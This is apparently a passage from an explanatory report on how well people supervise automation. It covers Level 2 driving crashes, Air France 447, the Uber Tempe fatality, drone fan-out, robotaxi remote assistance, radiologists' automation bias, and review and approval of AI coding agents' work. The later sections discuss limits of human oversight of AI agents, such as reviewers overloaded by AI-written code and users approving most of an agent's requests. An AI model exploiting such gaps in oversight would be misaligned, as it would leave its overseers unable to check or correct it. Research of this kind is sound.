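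NHTSA has since opened investigations into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). One began in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another began in October 2025 after dozens of reports of cars breaking traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Some of those reports were complaints from owners, which can reveal a pattern but don't confirm what the system was doing. These investigations partly concern the car's errors, but they also raise the question of why the driver didn't intervene.

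### Does training help?

Results so far are not encouraging for training, which is meant to correct the misunderstandings that may lead drivers to over-rely on automation. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who attended a half-hour class crashed almost as often as those who only read a two-page manual. The two groups also faced different obstacles and received different reminders, but a large benefit from the class would probably have produced a bigger gap.

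In a 2019 driving simulator study, Boelhouwer and colleagues told some drivers what a partly automated car could and could not do, then presented situations in which drivers had to decide whether to take over. The information did not help them decide correctly. A driver can know a general rule, such as that the car may not detect stationary objects, and still fail to recognise within two seconds that the shape ahead is one.

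Training may be more promising when it teaches people to recognise specific situations, as DeGuzman and colleagues did. But their study had no untrained group, so a trial comparing trained and untrained drivers is still needed.

Training can also cover only what the teacher knows. According to the NTSB, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for vehicles it had never detected moving if the car was going faster than 65 mph. At higher speeds, the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily could cause a rear-end crash. The owner's manual said that the system was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit, so the San Antonio driver could not have learned from it that his cruise control would not slow down for the stationary Honda.

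The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either BlueCruise crash or in its earlier investigations of Level 2 cars. It investigated only a small number of serious crashes, and the drivers may not be typical. Among new users or people driving a rental car, training could still prevent errors that rarely lead to a federal investigation. But it does little for a driver who knows to watch the road and looks at a screen anyway. Beggiato and Krems also found that drivers forget limits they never encounter, so the effect of training fades.

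### What better warnings can achieve

There is fairly good evidence that warnings change where drivers look. In the Volvo experiments, drivers stopped looking away for more than eight seconds once they received reminders. Those drivers also had fuller instructions, but the most obvious explanation is that the reminders interrupted long looks. Preventing such looks is worthwhile in itself, because a driver who looks away for eight seconds at 70 mph travels 250 metres without seeing the road.

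Shorter looks away from the road matter too. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid it. After looks inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and none crashed. After looks of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The drivers were steering manually, so the times may not carry over exactly to Level 2, but a system that shortens looks away from the road should leave more drivers with enough time to avoid a hazard.

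With cameras, drivers may also be able to take their hands off the wheel without becoming less attentive. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* describes a German research project that compared hands-off with hands-on driving in surveys, simulators and field tests, and found that hands-off driving did not impair drivers' visual attention.

A camera can help even when the driver ignores its warnings, because the car can act on the camera's data. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), the previous edition of the rules, rewards cars that issue collision warnings or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. At 75 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres in 0.2 seconds. A distracted driver may need these earlier warnings, though they would annoy an attentive one. This works only if the car detects the hazard. In Philadelphia,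 the sensors did not register the stationary car until 0.4 seconds before impact, and even then the detection was too uncertain to trigger braking.

Warnings are least able to correct wrong expectations like those of the Volvo drivers who crashed despite the reminders. A system that interrupts long glances away from the road can deal with a driver who is not watching, but it cannot detect that a driver watching an obstacle expects the car to steer around it.

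### Testing whether warnings prevent crashes

Fewer long looks away from the road should mean fewer crashes, but the benefit may be smaller than the change in glances suggests. Drivers may learn to look up just often enough to avoid a warning, as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. They may also take more risks because they trust the car to warn them. Researchers need to compare crash rates with and without the warnings to measure the benefit.

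Carmakers could run such a comparison when they change their warnings by software update. They would send the new version to half of their cars, chosen at random, and to the rest several months later. Until then, the two groups would differ only in their warnings. Carmakers would count the crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, then divide each group's count by the miles it drove with the automation on.

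As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that relevant crashes happen once every five million miles of Level 2 driving and that each car covers 4,000 such miles a year. If the new warnings halved the crash rate, the carmaker would need about 60,000 cars in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the warnings cut the rate by a fifth, it would need about 440,000. Tesla's recall covered about two million cars, enough for either test if Tesla had introduced the update in random stages.

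The comparison would also need complete crash records, which do not yet exist in the United States. Federal rules do not require a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored road images and automation data recorded nothing about the crash.

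## Do trained professionals and other systems fare better?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students, volunteers or ordinary drivers. An employer has more options than a carmaker because it can choose who supervises a machine, train them for rare failures, put two people on the same watch and write procedures for them. Airlines do all of this, but one of the best-known failures of supervision happened in an airliner.

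### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Four and a half minutes earlier, it had been in level cruise at 35,000 feet (AeroSafety World, 2012).

The autopilot had been flying, leaving the crew little to do. The captain had gone to rest. The two first officers left in the cockpit were awake and had been discussing the weather and turbulence, so there is little sign that boredom had made them inattentive. But hours on autopilot give pilots no practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude, and these two had not been trained in it either.

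Then ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the faulty readings and disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle. The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. The French accident investigator, the BEA, attributed his excessive movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection" in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

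The pilots then became overloaded, as they had to fly by hand, decide which instruments to believe and make sense of a series of messages and alarms. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the pilots never recognised the stall. Neither did the captain, who returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

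The AF447 pilots did not apply the drill for unreliable airspeed. According to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, the BEA also said in its report that a lack of training in high-altitude handling had made the problem worse. FlightGlobal adds that the captain had not said clearly who was in charge while he rested, which the BEA thought might have set the tone for the poor teamwork that followed.

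One accident cannot show how much each of these factors mattered. It also makes pilots look worse than similar cases do. The BEA reviewed 13 other cases in which similar Airbus aircraft lost their airspeed readings, and the crews kept control in all of them.

### Two pilots, callouts and simulators

An airline crew divides the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. The pilot monitoring has to say certain things aloud at set moments, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its target altitude, and the pilot flying has to confirm them. These callouts give the crew something to do when little is happening, and they make a missed check noticeable because the other pilot expects the callout.

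A second person helps less than one might expect. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared pairs of people with individuals in a simulated flight task. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the computer aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. The participants were students, but evidence from real cockpits is similar. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, most of them harmless, of which the crews caught 18 percent. On Asiana flight 214, three pilots in the cockpit missed the same mode change.

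Two people who watch the same display can miss the same thing for the same reason. If each of two pilots independently missed 10 percent of failures, together they would miss 1 percent. But if both trust the autothrottle, or each assumes that the other is checking it, they miss the same failures and do little better than one person.

Simulators let pilots practise every few months for failures they may never face in service, such as an engine failure, which keeps their response fresh. But the training is less effective when pilots know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots did well when an emergency was presented as it was in training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. After the crash of Air France 447, the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, called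 for training that prepares crews for surprise, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Pilots also usually have more time than drivers to respond to a problem. An aircraft in cruise has miles of empty air around it, so the crew can often spend a minute working out what has gone wrong, whereas a driver approaching a stationary car may have five seconds. Although the first ten seconds contributed much to the loss of Air France 447, the crew still had time to correct the mistake. Airline experience therefore shows that well-supported people can supervise automation under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence that a driver alone on a motorway can.

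### The paid safety driver in Tempe

Companies that test self-driving cars have put professionals in the driver's seat to catch the cars' failures. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains what went wrong.

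The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency, relying on the safety driver instead. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking.

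The safety driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

At 45 mph, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who noticed the woman when the sensors did, and took the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, would have travelled 55 metres before braking and about 26 more before stopping, leaving about 32 metres. At night, a person might have seen her later than the sensors did, but that margin allowed for some delay. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

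The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue, drugs, alcohol and poor knowledge of the system as factors. It called the Uber safety driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber for not guarding against it. This is strong evidence that being paid and knowing the system are not enough to keep a person watching. The NTSB also found that Uber oversaw its safety drivers poorly, so the case is weaker evidence about professionals under close supervision.

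In the weeks before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which removed important redundancy, according to The Verge (2019). A colleague in the next seat could have seen the phone, which is easier than spotting a pedestrian. Pairs may therefore be better at keeping each other attentive than at catching the same failure.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

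Once a machine rarely needs help, an employer has a reason to give one person several machines to supervise. This could solve underload, such as the boredom of drone operators who wait 20 minutes between tasks, but it risks overloading the supervisor.

Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long a person needs to put it right. Then:

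fan-out = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can look after five others in those 10 minutes, which makes six in total.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic because drones also have to wait. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time, *WT*, to the interaction time:

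fan-out = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each drone waits 2 minutes on average, the same operator can handle 3.5 drones, or three in practice.

Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, and measured how long the drones waited for their operator. Accounting for this waiting reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the type of automation. The reduction was 36 percent even when the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the easier scenario, 63 percent of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed a problem, compared with 72 percent in the harder one.

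One version of the display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to avoid them, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages could easily differ in a larger study.

Another flaw in the basic formula is that an operator with six drones would be busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four drones would keep this operator busy 67 percent of the time, before allowing for any waiting.

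*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared simulator studies and found that estimates of how many vehicles one operator could control ranged from 1 to 12. Operators who had to approve each of the computer's plans could manage four or five. Estimates of 8 to 12 came from systems with more automation, including some that acted unless the operator vetoed the action.

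More vehicles per person can therefore mean less checking of each decision. In one of the studies, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and attacked more objects that were not targets. Cummings and colleagues also describe the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. It shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and the operators lacked training, so automation bias was probably not the only cause.

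### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have changed the supervisor's job. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not drive the cars or monitor them continuously. A car sends them a request when a situation is ambiguous, and it can reject the advice they send back. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each.

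Under the fan-out formula, one person can serve 43 cars only if each car runs alone for 42 times as long as it takes to help it. Assuming a request takes 30 seconds, each car must run alone for 21 minutes between requests. To keep the assistant busy less than 70 percent of the time, that interval must be about half an hour.

Parked cars seldom need help, so distance driven may be a better guide to the assistants' workload. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. An assistant who spends 70 percent of the hour on 30-second requests could answer 84, or about one for every four miles driven. The staffing figures therefore fit anything from very rare requests to fairly frequent ones.

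Only the companies know the real rate. Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them for it, but none would disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The duties of remote staff also differ between companies. Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

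The fan-out formula treats the machines as independent, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many of Waymo's cars needing help at the same time. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but sent so many requests that a backlog built up and added to the congestion. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, they can clear 140 a minute. If 500 cars send requests at once, the last will wait more than three and a half minutes for an answer.

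Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, as Stanford CIS points out, so assistants may have to free the cars in the right order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. As in an alarm flood, a common cause produced many requests at once.

Remote assistance avoids the vigilance problem because the car requests help when it needs it. But the assistant cannot correct an error the car has not detected, and the assistant's answers can be wrong. Senator Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, even though the car could reject an assistant's advice.

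### Doctors and AI advice

Radiologists have years of training and more time than a driver. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether these advantages protect them from bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

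| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, so its figure is imprecise.

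Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Whether AI advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 percent more cancers than those who followed the usual procedure. Automation bias is a harm to weigh against that benefit, and it mainly affects patients whose scans the AI misreads.

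Using AI may also erode the skill doctors need to overrule it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics began using it to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

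The doctors were experienced, and the change came within months. But the study was not randomized, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. If this pattern holds elsewhere, brief practice at the controls will not preserve the judgement that a supervisor needs.

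### Reviewing software written by AI

Programmers increasingly supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files and running commands. The usual safeguard is code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

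| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many changes as before went through without human review. People also commented on more changes than before, but that number grew more slowly than the total.

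Complacency alone does not explain this, because the company chose to send some changes through automatic approval and reviewers had too much AI-written work to check, as the overload view would predict. Reviewers were not noticeably more careless with AI's work. When He and colleagues compared similar pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9 percent more comments.

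The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. However, reversals are a crude measure and miss faults that nobody has found yet. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had an unusually strong commitment to AI.

Developers can review closely when they have fewer changes to read. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well and accepted less than 44 percent of the code that AI generated.

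### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can also ask permission before each risky step, such as deleting a file. In March 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests.

That figure does not show that people approve without reading, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent of requests if only one in 500 were harmful. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to insert requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is in much the same position as a radiologist whose AI is nearly always right.

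Experienced users change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, an arrangement that works badly in cars. It may work better with code, where many mistakes can be undone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt.

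### What carries over from driving

Of these risks, automation bias has the strongest evidence of occurring across different kinds of work. Researchers have found it in separate studies of simulated flight, drone control and radiology, though how often it occurs varies with the task and the person.

The limit on how many things one person can attend to also applies widely, since a queue forms whenever requests arrive faster than that person can answer them. But a capacity of four or five drones doesn't predict how many agents a programmer can manage, because the neglect and interaction times are different.

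Takeover times and limits on glances away from the road are specific to driving. A reviewer can safely leave a pull request until the next morning. Supervising an agent that can send money or delete a database without approval is more like supervising a car, because it may do damage before anyone looks.

Comparisons between code review and the vigilance decrement are only analogies so far. A code reviewer makes one decision after another at their own pace, whereas a driver using Level 2 automation waits for something that may never happen. He and colleagues measured how many changes people reviewed, not whether reviewers missed more faults as a session went on.

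### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, those people must be able to remain aware of possible automation bias, and to disregard the output or stop the system.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

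Making people aware of automation bias may achieve only part of what the law intends. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, teaching people about this bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the computer had failed to report.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are a better safeguard than two people checking together, provided the second person does not know what the first decided.

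## What role should the human have?

Warnings, training and second reviewers are all attempts to make people better supervisors. A designer can instead give the human a different job. In a car, the human could:

- keep supervising, with better support
- leave the driving entirely to cars that need no human watch
- look away, but take over when the car asks
- drive, while the automation shares the controls or steps in after a mistake

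*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) groups the remedies for inattentive supervision into six solution areas. A designer can avoid the supervising role, reduce it, or change how it feels to the driver. A designer who keeps the role can train, select or reward people to do it better, give them information that helps them understand the automation, or take account of the road and traffic. The table shows the main remedies used in each role.

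| Role | What the human does | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Better-supported supervisor | Watches the road throughout | Training and rewards, clearer information, attention to road and traffic, shorter watches |
| Passenger | Nothing | Avoiding the role |
| Fallback on request | Takes over after a warning | Avoiding the watch but keeping the takeover |
| Driver with backup | Drives | Changing how the help feels, attention to road and traffic |

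Cabrall and colleagues also surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors engaged. About 70 percent or more of the studies recommended clearer information or attention to the surroundings, and about half recommended training or less supervision. Fewer than 5 percent recommended avoiding the supervisory role. Researchers who study how to keep supervisors engaged have usually accepted that there will be supervisors, so the low figure doesn't show that experts reject doing so.

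### Better support for the supervisor

People and machines make different mistakes, so a driver and a car together could avoid crashes that either would have alone. Even an imperfect driver would help, because catching most of the car's failures would prevent most of its crashes. Warnings can also stop drivers from looking away for long, as they did in the Volvo experiments.

Designers can also shorten the periods people spend monitoring. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people monitored automation better after doing the task by hand for a while. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched people between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Shorter cycles improved performance, but people had to work harder.

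The reason a car hands back control also matters. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away. Yet many Level 2 cars respond to ignored warnings by handing control back to the inattentive driver.

The main objection to having people supervise automation is that they cannot do it well enough, however much support they get. Banks and colleagues (2018) filmed people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on public roads and saw signs of complacency and over-trust. They proposed allowing only two roles, "driver driving" and "driver not driving". Under their proposal, a car could automate either steering or speed, but not both until it could drive without the human.

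Defenders of Level 2 can reply that a car with good automation and a poor supervisor might still crash less often than an average driver does alone. Laboratory studies of attention cannot settle this, because it depends on crash rates.

### Cars that need no supervisor

Automation that doesn't need a human supervisor removes the risk that the supervisor will fail to watch it. A company developing a Level 4 car also has a stronger reason to fix the car's faults before release, because it cannot rely on customers to catch them.

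But Level 4 cars work only in set conditions, and private buyers may have to wait years for one that suits their journeys. If supervised automation prevents crashes in the meantime, banning it would lead to more deaths. Companies also normally test driverless cars with a safety driver first, so people would still have to supervise automation during testing, as Uber's safety driver failed to do in Tempe.

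An employer can watch its test drivers more closely than a carmaker can watch its customers. The number of people in the role also falls from millions of drivers to a few thousand employees. The remaining human work can be remote assistance.

### Taking over on request

Level 3 allows drivers to look away from the road, which many of them do anyway. Cabrall and colleagues cite Beggiato and colleagues (2015), whose participants found Level 2 more exhausting than manual driving or Level 3 because they had to supervise continuously.

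A driver who has been reading may need longer to take over safely than the car can give. The international rules for Level 3 try to address this problem by making the car responsible for emergencies. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which European countries apply, the car must brake or steer by itself to avoid an imminent collision. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself, but it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before starting to do so. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

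A car that can do all this is already close to Level 4, so critics can ask why it needs the human at all. One answer is that the human can handle planned changes while the car handles surprises. Most requests to take over need not be emergencies. For example, a car can predict that its motorway is about to end and give the driver a minute's notice. This arrangement is weakest when the car itself suddenly develops a fault, because stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous even when the car does it smoothly.

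### Automation as backup

The driver can also keep driving while the machine keeps watch. Each is better suited to that role, since people stay attentive more easily when they have to act and computers don't get bored.

In shared control, the driver and the automation act on the controls at the same time. The steering wheel might push gently towards the middle of the lane, and the driver can follow or resist the push. Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) found that this kind of help improved safety and reduced steering variation in a simulator. Donald Norman suggested in 2007 that designers could make a car feel looser and less stable than it was, so that drivers would take more care.

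With backup control, the automation takes over only when something goes wrong. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared this with the opposite arrangement, using 31 people in a simulated car who occasionally had to change a CD. In the backup condition, the car took over the steering once the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In the forced-manual condition, the car normally steered itself and gave the steering back when the driver looked away.

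Drivers with backup stayed closer to the middle of the lane than in manual driving and reported the lowest workload. Their largest departures from the middle were also smaller than in the forced-manual condition. These results support the idea that a car should help a distracted driver rather than hand control to them. But the road had no other traffic and the car controlled its own speed, so the experiment tested only lane keeping.

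The objection to backup is that drivers will come to rely on it and look away more because they know the car will intervene. One response is for the car to help only when needed. Petermeijer and colleagues found in 2015 that steering support that acted only on larger errors avoided the complacency that followed continuous support. Another is not to tell drivers that the backup exists.

### The 91-person simulator study

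In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested both replies. They divided 91 university students into seven groups. Two groups supervised Level 2 automation, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off. Four groups drove with different kinds of backup, and the last drove manually.

Each drive lasted under three minutes. Throughout the drive, participants had to remember and enter digits shown on a laptop, which took their eyes off the road. A fallen tree blocked the lane after about one minute, and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The automation could not avoid either obstacle. In the supervised cars, drivers had roughly 5 seconds to respond to the tree and 2 to the motorcycle.

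| Group | Drivers analysed | Time classified as distracted | Fallen tree | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off | 13 | 76% | 10 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Supervising, hand on wheel | 13 | 74% | 2 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Driving with backup | 51 | 54% | 30 collided | 15 collided |
| Driving manually | 12 | 53% | None collided | None collided |

Supervising drivers were distracted for much longer than the other groups, although every group had the same task on the laptop. This is good evidence that people take on more distraction when the car steers. The difference appeared in less than three minutes, so it did not depend on a long, boring drive.

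Holding the wheel seemed to help with the tree, which conflicts with the Volvo result. The two studies may have involved different failures. Cabrall's participants were busy with a laptop, and a hand on the wheel may have reminded them that they were responsible for steering. The Volvo drivers were watching the obstacle and expected the car to avoid it, and holding the wheel would not change that expectation.

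The results for backup are worse than the study's conclusions suggest. Drivers with backup hit the obstacles in 45 of 102 encounters, while manual drivers hit none in 24. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to artefacts of the experiment. The system malfunctioned in 18 of these, and in the other 19 the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation.

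It is reasonable to set aside the malfunctions when judging the idea of backup. The 19 failed attempts are harder to dismiss, because any backup system needs a rule for when the driver is in charge again. In this experiment, drivers had to look at the road for 4 seconds before they regained control. A programming error had doubled the intended 2 seconds, but even 2 seconds would have used up all the time available before the motorcycle. A real system would need to let the driver override it immediately.

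Cabrall and colleagues also compared two triggers for handing control to the automation. Under one, the automation took over whenever the driver looked away for long enough. Under the other, it also had to predict that the car would leave the road or hit something. This more selective trigger cut the automation's share of the drive from 56 to 17 percent, and drivers who could see when the automation was active preferred this trigger. The researchers concluded that it was just as safe, because drivers did not spend significantly more time off the road. But those drivers collided in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 under the simpler trigger. Malfunctions may explain some of the gap, but these results do not show that the two triggers were equally safe.

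Hiding the backup made no significant difference to how much drivers looked away. This is weak support for secrecy, because three minutes was too short for anyone to learn to depend on a visible system. In ordinary use, an owner would also discover a hidden system the first time it took over the steering.

There is much better evidence for simpler forms of backup. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver in charge and acts only when a crash is close. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that American studies covering several carmakers found about 50 percent fewer rear-end crashes in cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane reduce the relevant crashes by about 7 to 12 percent.

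### Do Level 2 cars crash less?

Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tested whether Level 2 automation prevents more crashes than these simpler features. She compared police-reported crashes per mile among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and among BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017. The data came from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022.

The table compares cars that had both Level 2 and the relevant safety feature with cars that had only the safety feature. Drivers mostly use Level 2 on limited-access roads, which have no ordinary junctions, such as interstates. They seldom use it on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

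| Crashes | Limited-access roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW and Mini, leaving the lane | 11% lower, not significant | No significant difference |

The Nissan figures for slow roads give reason to doubt the apparent benefit of Level 2 on limited-access roads. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. According to IIHS (2024), the Rogues with Level 2 were more likely to have better headlights. Consistent with this, the difference in lane departure crashes on limited-access roads was larger in the dark. Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes.

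This does not show that Level 2 has no effect, because Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on. In another study she cites, drivers used Volvo's system for an average of only 8 to 20 percent of their miles on limited-access roads. If BMW drivers used theirs for 20 percent of such miles, and it prevented half of the lane departures that would have happened while it was on, the overall rate would fall by just 10 percent.

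The BMW result was compatible with anything from a 32 percent fall to a 17 percent rise in the overall crash rate, so the system could still greatly reduce or increase crashes while it is on. For example, a system that raised the crash rate by half while in use would raise the overall rate by only 10 percent. The cars were also early models, and newer systems may do better or worse.

The possible safety gain from Level 2 driving automation is limited. Cicchino estimates that 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 happened on interstates and were of types that Level 2 might prevent.

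### Why manufacturers' figures are hard to compare

Carmakers sometimes publish much more favourable figures, in which their cars crash less often per mile with the automation on than off. This comparison can mislead even if every number is correct.

Differences between types of road account for much of the problem. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26 percent of miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10 percent of crashes, so they had about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads. A system that drivers used only on interstates would appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes even if it had no effect on safety. When Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported.

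Drivers also choose when to use the automation. They use it less on sharp curves, for example, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so manual driving includes more of the difficult miles. Comparing automated driving with the national average introduces further differences. That average includes old cars without emergency braking, and buyers of new cars with optional automation may drive differently from other people.

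A fair test would compare the same drivers on similar roads in similar weather, with the system on and off. Even this comparison could mislead, because if a driver takes over just before a crash, an automation failure may be counted as a crash in manual mode.

### Robotaxi crash rates

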